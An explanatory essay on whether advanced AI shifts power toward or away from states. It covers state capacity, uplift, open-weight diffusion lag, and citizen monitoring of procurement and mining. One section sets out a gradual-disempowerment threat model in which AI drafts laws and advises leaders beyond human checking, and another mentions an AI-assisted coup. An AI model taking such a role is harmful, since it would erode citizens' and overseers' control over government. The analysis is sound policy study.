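# Advanced AI and the power of non-state actors to influence, harm or hide from states

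## What gives states power over other groups, and who are the non-state actors?

A non-state actor is any person or organization that acts politically or economically without being part of a government. Non-state actors include residents' associations, newspapers, multinational companies, drug cartels, insurgent armies and individuals with a laptop. Governments have usually been more powerful than all of them because they can lawfully use force, collect taxes and keep records on everyone in their territory. With advanced AI, almost anyone can now buy some of the skilled labor that only large organizations could once assemble. Governments can buy it too, so it is unclear whether they or non-state actors will benefit more.

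Political scientists define state capacity as a government's practical ability to collect taxes, enforce laws, keep order and deliver services. Two governments with the same laws can differ hugely in state capacity. For example, one might be able to identify a driver who ran a red light and send the fine within a week, while the other cannot pay its police.

### Force, taxes and records

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of force in "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture published in 1919 (abridged in Hurst 2019, *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*). Weber defined the state by its means rather than its goals. In his definition, a state successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force inside its own borders, and everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. In many countries, for example, a supermarket guard may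 hold a shoplifter until the police come, but commits a crime by beating the shoplifter.

The word "successfully" matters in that definition. If a gang punishes thieves on a housing estate and residents take their disputes to it, the state's claim has partly failed there, even though the law has not changed.

Weber also argued that a ruler needs two things to maintain such a claim, which are obedient staff, kept loyal by pay and status, and the physical equipment of administration and war. In Weber's account, modern states began when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance away from private holders. Anyone who has wanted to fight a state since then has had to build some of these means for themselves, including a staff to keep the accounts.

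States pay their staff with taxes. Employers help collect them by deducting tax from wages and reporting those wages to the tax office, which is called third-party reporting. Taxing is much harder when nobody reports. In the 1790s the French government tried a tax on doors and windows, which the political scientist James C. Scott describes in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. An assessor could estimate a house's size by walking around it and counting the openings. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. The government could recover the money by charging more per opening, but Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

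The assessor wanted legibility, Scott's term for the extent to which a society's people, property and transactions are recorded in a form that a government can read and act on. Scott gives the example of a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. These names work for locals but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state labels the road Route 77 on its maps.

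States took centuries to build records like these, often against resistance. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, quoted in Reason's *How to Think Like the Ruling Class*, calls the premodern state "partially blind". When Florence tried in 1427 to list its inhabitants with their wealth, land and ages, a third of households in the city declared a family name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The use of family names fell roughly in step with the presence of officials. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

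The three advantages depend on one another. Officials cannot tax businesses they cannot find, and police eventually stop working if nobody pays them. Scott points out that officials need the same records to deliver a disability benefit and to keep watch on political enemies. He adds that large companies simplify and standardize the world just as states do, but must make a profit from it. A payment company may well know more about a town's trade than the local tax office.

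Whether a loss of state power is good or bad depends on which state loses it. This idea is central to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of a "narrow corridor" between states too weak to protect people and states too strong for people to restrain.

### Who the non-state actors are

When security writers discuss non-state actors, they mostly mean dangerous ones. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, names individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organizations. *AI could empower non-state actors and overwhelm security organizations* (2025), by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, covers more, including both "friendly and hostile" actors. It is more useful to sort non-state actors by their goals and resources than by how alarming they are.

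Citizen groups, journalists and advocates want officials to change a decision, obey their own rules or disclose something. They have volunteers, reputation and legal rights, but rarely much money. They also need the state to function, because a court victory over a polluting factory changes little if no inspector visits it.

Firms want profit, and the largest have more money, data and engineers than many governments. Most of their dealings with the state are lawful and routine, such as lobbying, contracting and tax planning. The companies that build AI are unusual among firms because they decide which of the other groups may use their best products. Policy Horizons Canada thinks private AI firms could become the main players in cybersecurity and intelligence, including in work traditionally regarded as the government's.

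Criminal networks want money and mostly want the state to leave them alone. They have cash and are willing to use violence, but they cannot advertise for staff or sue a partner who cheats. Armed and terrorist groups want to replace a government, drive it out of a region or frighten it into concessions. Some hold territory and run something close to a government, while others are a few dozen people in hiding.

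Lone individuals may have any of these aims. They have the fewest resources and have always been limited to what one person can know and do in a day, but they have no accomplices who might expose them.

The boundary between state and non-state actors is not always clear. Governments once licensed privateers, private ships that captured enemy merchant ships for a share of the cargo, and some governments now hire hackers or arm militias in much the same way. Qi Haotian, in a reply published alongside Chan's essay, observes that private companies, research communities and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use. A workable rule is to classify an act by who directs it. A hacker who breaks into a foreign ministry on a government's orders adds to that government's power, but is a non-state actor when selling stolen card numbers for personal profit.

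### Influence, harm and concealment

AI could change how these groups influence, harm or hide from a state. Influence means monitoring officials and pressing demands on them, for instance by searching procurement records, filing objections or bringing lawsuits. Harm means attacking the state, or the people and systems it has a duty to protect. Hiding means concealing economic activity from officials so that they can't tax or stop it.

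Harm challenges the state's monopoly on force, and concealment makes it harder for the state to collect taxes and keep records. Influence mostly works through the state's own courts, elections and offices, and it often makes the government more legible to citizens. People use all three for good and bad ends. A front group for a foreign power can press demands on officials, and a family under a dictatorship may hide its savings from officials who would steal them.

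The same ability can also be used to influence a state or to harm it. Policy Horizons Canada expects that AI analysis of public data could let new actors track and predict the movements of police and soldiers. A reporter could use this to document a massacre, and an armed group could use it to plan an ambush.

### More than before, or more than the state?

Suppose a smuggling ring with AI can forge twice as many convincing invoices as before, while the customs service, also with AI, can check four times as many. The ring has made an absolute gain because it can do more than before, but it has lost ground relative to the state. Policy Horizons Canada is concerned with relative gains when it warns that non-state actors might deploy AI faster than governments, leaving security organizations constantly racing to catch up. The warning is foresight with no measurements to support it, and Policy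 Horizons Canada acknowledges in the same paper that nobody knows who will use AI more quickly and effectively.

Whether relative or absolute gains matter depends on the activity. Tax evaders and tax authorities compete directly, so only relative gains count. But someone who uses a chatbot to understand a planning notice benefits without making the council worse off. A person planning a mass-casualty attack only needs to be capable enough to get past the defenses in their way once, even if the state is more capable overall.

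Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with other available tools. Chan uses "malicious uplift" to mean the amplification of harmful capabilities, which can happen when AI makes existing activities faster and larger or gives a group abilities it never had. Qi measures uplift against the actor's baseline skills. The amount of uplift measured depends heavily on the baseline chosen. If a chatbot explains something that a library book explains equally well, the user has gained some convenience but very little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

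METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small example of how to make such a comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which is used for training an AI model further. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot that compared two AI models on one technical task. It did not measure the uplift over having no AI, and the 1.8 figure can't be applied to other tasks, such as forging invoices or organizing a protest.

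### What anyone can get hold of

In 2021, Brookings' *Democratizing harm* described how cheap off-the-shelf products were starting to let terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers use AI to mount drone attacks, cyberattacks and online influence operations. A few years earlier, only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could do this.

Since then, AI products have come to include agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. Agents are usually measured by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. In March 2025, the time horizon on METR's software tasks was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,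 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is better established than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true figure for the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

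In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. That gap is a reason for caution about what agents can do for a campaign group or a smuggler, whose work seldom has a checkable answer. Agents can finish day-long software tasks, but that does not mean they can finish day-long tasks of every kind.

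Advanced AI models are cheap to use. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling about five- to tenfold a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, costs $2 for every million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $10 for every million it writes, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

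Access depends on more than price, because the developers of the most capable models keep them on servers they control, where staff can watch for misuse and close accounts. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it work) and run the model outside the developer's supervision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that users can run such a model privately, without sending data to the developer, and that no company can alter it or take it away from them. This would be useful both to a newsroom protecting its sources and to an extortionist. The paper adds that users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and that the developer can never reverse the release.

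The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its availability to anyone in open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. AISI regards this lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, but by this method the gap grows by a day every day until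 somebody releases a better open model. Most flagship open-weight releases since 2024 arrived two to six months behind, with no clear trend among the cases Raschka lists (71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3). Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the full lag longer.

The lag is also longer for some skills. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. For hacking skills, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI, testing slightly earlier models, measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Three months is therefore a fair figure for general ability but probably too short for the skills that worry security services most.

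The largest open-weight models need servers, which most people would have to rent from a company that knows who is paying. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year or less. A group that wants to avoid outside companies may therefore wait up to a year after a capability first appears, while one willing to rent servers waits three or four months.

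## Why might AI shift power away from states, or toward them?

AI could push a state toward either of the two dangers described in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the narrow corridor, which several writers have applied to AI.

### The narrow corridor

The two economists call the state Leviathan, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did in the 17th century. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. A despotic Leviathan is a state too strong for society to restrain. In the corridor between them, the state can enforce the law and citizens are organized enough to make officials obey it.

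People without a state are not necessarily free. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Robinson use the phrase "cage of norms" for stateless societies that control violence through restrictive customs. Someone whose clan forbids a marriage, for example, has no court to appeal to. A state can break such customs, but citizens then have to limit the state's power.

Officials and citizens keep trying to gain power, so a society can stay in the corridor only if the two sides gain it at a similar pace. The economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which the runners must keep running to stay in the same place. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) models this race mathematically. In the model, elites build state capacity, which makes the country more productive and helps them control people, while citizens build their capacity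 to act together. The state stays weak if society begins much stronger than the elite, and becomes despotic if the elite begins much stronger. If they start close to balance, they keep competing. In an earlier version of the model, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic, and Inclusive States*, the states that compete with their citizens develop more capacity than the despotic ones.

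So stronger citizens can mean a stronger state. The model also implies that the same outside change can push one country into the corridor and another out of it. AI that helps people organize might restrain a dictatorship but bring down a government that barely functions. In the Harvard Political Review interview *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, Acemoglu gave equal weight to how hard it is to enter the corridor and to stay in it.

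### How AI could push a society out

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Most of the mechanisms they describe are predictions about such systems, supported by only a few cases from existing technology.

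AI might shift power away from states by making private agreements easier to reach. Suppose a bakery's machines wake 200 neighbors at four every morning. The neighbors might happily share the price of soundproofing, but nobody wants to spend months asking what each household would contribute and chasing the ones that don't pay, so the council bans early baking instead. Economists call the kind of deal the neighbors failed to make a Coasean bargain, after Ronald Coase. Bullock and colleagues think that AI agents could gather the information, negotiate and enforce the terms, which would leave the council with less to regulate. Easier bargaining could replace a good deal of regulation, but courts would still be needed to make a cheating neighbor pay. Bullock and colleagues also worry about who else will find it easier to coordinate. They raise the possibility of an AI-assisted coup in which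 many participants do not know what they are taking part in.

Easier coordination could also produce what they call "AI-native" organizations, which would use hundreds or thousands of AI agents to manage networks of people and software. These might outcompete ordinary hierarchies, including government agencies. Samuel Hammond, one of the three authors, had already given a precedent in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. In New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years as ride-hailing apps took over. Hammond describes this as a small-scale regime change, from a public commission to private platforms that police drivers through ratings. The change was only partial, because the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission also licenses Uber and Lyft drivers.

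Governments can use AI to analyze far more records about their populations, while people can use it to build financial structures and false identities that are harder to see through. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race" and add that billions of AI agents might create so much activity that officials lose track even if nobody is hiding. They cite digital money as a precedent: electronic payments helped to shrink black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new option even though anyone can read its ledger. The two effects fell on different people, and something similar seems likely with AI.

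Automation can also make behavior easier for states to see without surveillance. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly overlook it. When Tesla wrote the same habit into its driving software, US regulators could see it, and in 2022 they had Tesla recall the update. Similarly, if a firm hands its paperwork to AI agents, regulators might strictly enforce rules that inspectors used to apply loosely.

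The last mechanism is the speed of adoption. If individuals and civic groups take up AI faster than governments do, Bullock and colleagues expect the state to lose both legitimacy and capacity. They cite a field test in which a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the flags, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent, which better software would not have fixed. Governments are adopting AI too, however. The US government began an inventory of its own AI uses in 2023 and listed more than 1,000, although the count does not measure how well they work.

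### A toy case

How much would slow adoption matter? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign group and a government department start out equally capable. The group's capability doubles every two years and the department's every six. After six years the group has doubled three times and is eight times as capable as before, while the department has doubled once. The group has gained fourfold on the state. After *t* years, the relative gain is

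2^(*t*/2) ÷ 2^(*t*/6) = 2^(*t*/3),

so the group's relative position doubles every three years.

The least realistic assumption is that the department and the group start with equal capability. If the department starts with 100 times the group's capability, the group needs about 20 years to catch up, and if it starts with 1,000 times, about 30. Growth rates are hard to predict that far ahead.

The case also assumes that the department falls further behind over time. In capability, it is four years behind the group after six years and eight years behind after twelve. Slow procurement might instead cause a fixed delay. If the department always gets the same tools four years late, both sides' capabilities double every two years, and the group's advantage stops growing once it reaches fourfold. Evidence that governments are late today is consistent with both possibilities, so distinguishing them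 would require measuring the delay over several years.

AI also doesn't speed up all of a group's work equally. Suppose half of each side's work is deskwork, which AI speeds up, and half is physical work, which it doesn't. If the group does its deskwork eight times as fast, it finishes its whole workload about 1.8 times as fast as before. If the department does its deskwork twice as fast, it finishes about 1.3 times as fast. The group's speed relative to the department rises fourfold for deskwork but only by about a third overall.

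Most importantly, a single number for "capability" leaves out force. A group that drafts legal objections eight times faster still cannot arrest anyone, while the state can freeze the group's bank account or seize its computers. The state can also catch up suddenly by hiring one of the companies that are ahead of it. However, the toy case understates the state's difficulty by including only one group. A real department may face thousands, and it has to answer them all even though many want opposite things.

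### X-ray glasses and airport security

In his first Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond uses a thought experiment to argue that AI could destabilize society. Everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, so a society designed around ordinary eyesight loses its privacy overnight. People could learn to live with being seen or line their walls and clothes with lead, or the government could ban the glasses and set up a force to inspect everyone's eyewear. Hammond thinks voluntary restraint would fail because each person gains from owning a pair whatever the neighbors do, even if everybody would prefer a world without them. AI similarly extracts information that was always present but hidden, such as a person's identity from the way they walk.

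Banning the glasses would require a very intrusive state, and Hammond argues that a few abusers could be enough to bring one about. He draws on Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", in which a small group that will not compromise sets the rule for everyone. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States introduced airport searches, the Patriot Act and new surveillance programs, much of which outlasted the fear that produced it. Hammond considers this an overreaction and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year.

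The hijackers showed that a small group could do terrible harm to a powerful state, yet the state ended up with more power over ordinary people than before. This doesn't fit well with the picture of a corridor in which power simply passes from one side to the other. If AI makes such attacks easier, it could immediately lead to a more despotic Leviathan. A state that tried to respond in the same way and failed might instead become an absent Leviathan, having lost both control and its citizens' trust.

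### What printing did to states

Hammond's historical case is the English Civil War, which began in 1642 and led to Parliament executing the king a few years later. Printing had reached Europe two centuries earlier, but printed output was only starting to grow explosively when the war began. Print helped religious dissenters find like-minded people and discover how much their neighbors disagreed with them. Hammond writes that controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643 and that radicals then organized more easily against the church.

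Historians usually date the collapse of English censorship to 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced it. That date helps Hammond's argument because it puts the collapse before the fighting began. But Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, so within two years the rebels were trying to control the press themselves. France also had printing presses, and its monarchy grew stronger over the same century. Printing may have made the English conflict more likely or more bitter, but it did not determine how such conflicts ended.

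Printing disrupted states, but it also helped to build them. Bullock and colleagues note that printing, together with a growing merchant class, made administrative record keeping possible and prepared the way for more centralized government. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond similarly describes Europe's scattered kingdoms and principalities merging into nation-states, with larger armies and professional tax collectors, around the time of the printing revolution, and adds that individual rights came to depend on these strong central governments. On this reading, printing brought a long period of violence and then far more capable states, so its history does little to support a forecast that AI will leave states permanently weak.

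A better-measured case supports the same conclusion. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could compare areas before and after politicians became able to monitor distant officials. They found that the bureaucracy grew when monitoring became easier. Before that, the government had relied on small networks of people who trusted one another.

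Even so, Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private firms are adopting it faster than governments are and constitutional rights limit how officials may use it. A US court cannot make defendants incriminate themselves, but most private organizations face no such rule. Weakening the state would not necessarily make people freer. Hammond compares Switzerland, whose 26 cantons govern themselves within a state that works well, with Afghanistan, where the state's weakness allowed the Taliban to supply order.

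The third essay extends the argument to 2040 and imagines private cities, failing regulators and companies as powerful as today's nation-states. Hammond calls it "informed speculation", and it is mainly useful as a list of things to watch. One of them is the gap between open and proprietary models, which Hammond expected to widen by 2028–2031. So far the lag has shown no clear trend.

### States that no longer need their citizens

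The opposing case starts from governments' dependence on people. Weber's ruler had to keep a staff obedient, and modern governments also need taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has done as much as elections, perhaps more, to keep states responsive. States paid for schools because they wanted productive workers, and extended political rights because they wanted motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on police officers to turn up for work, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

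AI could remove these dependencies one at a time. If AI systems produce most of what an economy sells, the profits can replace wages as the main source of tax, and the government loses a reason to educate its people or keep them content. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of police and soldiers whose loyalty it needs. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws until citizens struggled to understand or challenge them. All of this could happen without a coup or malicious AI, because governments would adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival countries.

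The closest parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, while rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The parallel is partial because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. An AI-funded state might need very few of either, so Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is harsher than evidence from oil states can confirm.

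AI could disempower citizens in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, crime falls, services improve and people still vote, but their votes and protests matter less. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms. Politicians may not gain the power that citizens lose, because they may come to rely on AI advice that they cannot check. A state could therefore gain much more power over its citizens while its nominal leaders lose control of it.

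Hammond and Kulveit both expect income to shift from human labor to AI, but they come to opposite conclusions about the state. In Hammond's scenario, tax revenue falls as AI accountants make everyone's financial affairs more complicated. Kulveit and colleagues assume that the government can tax AI profits. Which of them is right about taxation could differ by country. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the US government to strike a deal with its AI companies to replace lost income tax, giving the companies a say over how it spends the money. Other governments would have a harder time, because AI companies can book their profits in tax havens. AI could then give the United States a well-funded government that depends on a few firms, and leave poorer countries with an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

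### AI companies as powers

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how AI companies and the state might merge into an "AI complex". In this scenario, fear of falling behind China leads the US government to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It then finances them, favors some over others and protects their models from theft, until the boundary between the industry and the security services disappears. The companies could then punish a person, firm or country by cutting off access to AI that everyone has come to depend on.

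Elites might also lose interest in everyone else. In the 19th and 20th centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. Strikes would no longer threaten them if machines did the work. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, which people could bring about gradually without planning to.

Developers' ability to coerce others depends on a "moat", a lasting barrier that keeps competitors from catching up, but workers could lose leverage even without one. Carvalho thought the moat looked weaker after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. The roughly three-month gap between closed and open-weight models at the end of 2026 suggests that it is still weak. A company can't easily threaten a customer who can download something nearly as good. Carvalho replies that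 profits and power could move to whoever sells the most popular applications, and that running AI at scale may still take enormous amounts of computing power.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for developing and running frontier AI, and the 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. Most other governments reach the best models through foreign companies' cloud services, so they could lose access through a business decision or an export rule. If they did, attackers would still have models close to the frontier, and these governments might face stronger attacks without the best tools to defend themselves.

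The concentration of AI development in two countries does not by itself give their governments control over it. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), states can regulate markets, impose costs and restrict supplies such as advanced chips, but private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Even the chip restrictions depend on who is in office. One US administration wrote a broad rule on AI exports, and the next declined to enforce it, though it kept and adapted controls on advanced chips. Governments also have financial ties to these firms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies spend billions on computing, so contracts of that size probably give the government more familiarity with their work than control over it.

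While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before announcing this in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

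The US government spoke first. On December 2, its three lead cybersecurity bodies, ONCD, NSA and CISA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and described an "unprecedented" partnership with the industry. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told operators of the government's most secret systems to immediately speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

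For some time, two private companies had knowledge that any intelligence service would want, and the government learned of it because they chose to report it. Their statement cites no law that required them to. Ordinary product testing had put them in a stronger position than almost any other non-state actor has held, but they were still far from independent. They went promptly to the authorities and let officials help decide what the public would hear. They have no police or army, and a government can cut off the chips and electricity they need. If acts are classified by who directs them, the discovery was private and the disclosure was joint. This looks something like an early and fairly benign version of Carvalho's AI complex, although one episode of cooperation is weak evidence of a merger.

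The statement mentions reports to the US government but to no other. Other governments, whose banks and ministries may use the same cryptography, had to learn of the weaknesses from Washington or the companies unless they had found them on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI also cannot keep such knowledge to themselves indefinitely. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than before.

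## How can citizens use AI to monitor governments?

Most of what citizens need to monitor a government is usually in the state's own records, such as contracts, expense claims and court filings. Many of these records were public long before AI, but no newspaper or volunteer group could read them all.

### From records to a complaint

Ukrainian public bodies publish their purchases through Prozorro, where they announced 207,000 procurements in the last quarter of 2025. Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi (2026), in *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement*, describe open-source software that searches these purchases for unusual prices. They tested it on 16,103 food items.

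Someone has to get the records before AI can analyze them. In Ukraine, anyone can download them from Prozorro at almost no cost. Where records must be requested, AI can draft the request but can't make an agency answer. The Intercept (2026) needed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and help from a legal nonprofit, to obtain just over 400 pages on the US military's contracts with Anthropic and its main competitors.

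The records then have to be made comparable. One buyer may pay for sour cream by the jar and another by the kilogram, so the Ukrainian software reads the pack size from the description, calculates the price per kilogram and groups the item with similar goods. In other investigations, the important step is linking names. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2025) traced 345 flood-control projects worth 25.2 billion pesos (roughly $430 million) to six construction companies founded by one couple and their son.

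Language models have made this reading and sorting much less work. The New York Times built an AI agent to answer reporters' questions about roughly 3 million pages that the US Justice Department released on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The agent returned leads with citations within minutes. Smaller groups can get some of this help from tools such as Program Integrity Alliance's *Integrity Lab*, which lets people connect ordinary chatbots to US government audit reports.

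Software can then flag the odd cases. The Ukrainian system compares each price with the typical price in its group, and it processed all 16,103 items in about 38 seconds. The purchases included sugar at four times the usual price and butter at 470 hryvnias per gram, where an official had evidently entered the price of a kilogram. A person still has to separate suspicious prices from data-entry errors and then publish the finding or file a complaint, and somebody with power has to act on it.

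AI speeds up the middle of an investigation much more than its beginning or end. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, adds that even the middle is easier for some people than others. Language tools still work best in English, and investigations differ so much that reporters can seldom reuse what they built for an earlier one.

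### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a government has signed 1,000,000 contracts and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are corrupt. A detector catches 90% of the corrupt contracts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,500 corrupt contracts, but also 19,900 of the 995,000 honest ones, so only about 18% of the flagged contracts would be corrupt.

If *p* is the share of contracts that are corrupt, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest contracts that it flags by mistake, then

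share of flags that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more of the corrupt contracts would hardly make the detector's flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 5,000, only 20% of the contracts it flagged would be corrupt. Cutting the original detector's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 69%. With no change to the detector, the share would be 70% in a more corrupt country where 5% of contracts were corrupt.

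False alarms also take time to check. If a volunteer needs an hour for each flag, the 24,400 flags would take about 12 years of full-time work. Running the flagged contracts through another detector of the same quality would leave 4,050 true alarms and 398 false ones, making 91% of the remaining alarms correct, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two models that read the same mistyped price will probably both raise a false alarm.

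In the Ukrainian test, the first version of the software flagged about 4% of the food items, and 34% of its flags were worth an auditor's attention. An improved version raised that share to 64%. However, "worth attention" is a much lower standard than corruption, and 31 of the 54 confirmed items in the sample were data errors like the butter.

The labels also came from Anthropic's model Claude rather than from professional auditors. One of the researchers rechecked 80 items by hand and found six suspicious prices among the 36 items that neither the software nor Claude had flagged. The software may therefore miss more than its scores indicate. With these corrections included, the software's advantage over a simple statistical rule was no longer statistically significant.

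Checking can also go wrong, because the software's verdict may influence the checker. Claude confirmed 52% of the most suspicious items when it could see the verdict and 42% of the same items when it could not. The two rounds also differed in the reference prices Claude saw, so the verdict may not explain the whole gap, but it would still be sensible for volunteers to read a record before seeing its score.

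How much false alarms matter depends on how the monitor uses the flags. A newspaper needs only a few solid cases, so it can start with the strongest flags. Of the Ukrainian items with scores above 0.9, 89% proved worth a look. The New York Times treats its agent's output as leads and checks every finding against the original document. But a group that publicly names every official its software flags needs nearly all the flags to be right.

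Governments' own AI tools can make mistakes. GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, recounts how an AI tool written for the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, flagged more than 2,000 contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. Officials had not disclosed that AI was involved. Reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had grossly inflated the value of some contracts and flagged others directly tied to patient care. As agencies use software to make more decisions, citizens will need access to the software as well as the decisions.

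### Mines and fishing boats seen from space

Satellites partly solve the problem of access, because no official has to hand over a record. Amazon Mining Watch, a public website run by a group of nonprofits, searches satellite images for the scars that gold mines leave in the rainforest. Its neural networks classify land in squares 480 meters on a side. *Amazon Mining Watch* (Boyda, 2026) reports that the newest models detect 90% of mines and correctly classify 99% of squares without one.

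The models have examined roughly 2 billion squares since 2018, counting each place many times. A 1% error rate would therefore produce some 20 million false alarms, even though it sounds better than the imaginary contract detector's. All the mined land that the project had found in protected areas and Indigenous territories by the end of 2025 would fill only about 22,000 squares. The true error rate is probably lower than in the tests, because the developers deliberately collected difficult images, but the raw output would still be close to useless.

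Early versions of the models produced many false detections in the western Amazon, often because clouds made river sandbars look like mines. The developers retrained the models on those cloudy images. They also set a higher standard for isolated detections than for clustered ones, because mines tend to occur near other mines. A detection enters the permanent record only if the models find it again the following year. The newest alerts are therefore the least certain, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to stop a mine early.

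The website then combines detections with maps of land designations, which can help users judge whether a mine is likely to be illegal, according to Amazon Conservation's *Amazon Mining Watch*. Mongabay (2026), an environmental news service, reports that miners cleared 6,000 hectares of protected areas and Indigenous territories in the last three months of 2025, bringing the total since 2018 to 496,000 hectares. These figures came from the older models and leave out much of the mining in Colombia, where miners work in rivers and clear few trees.

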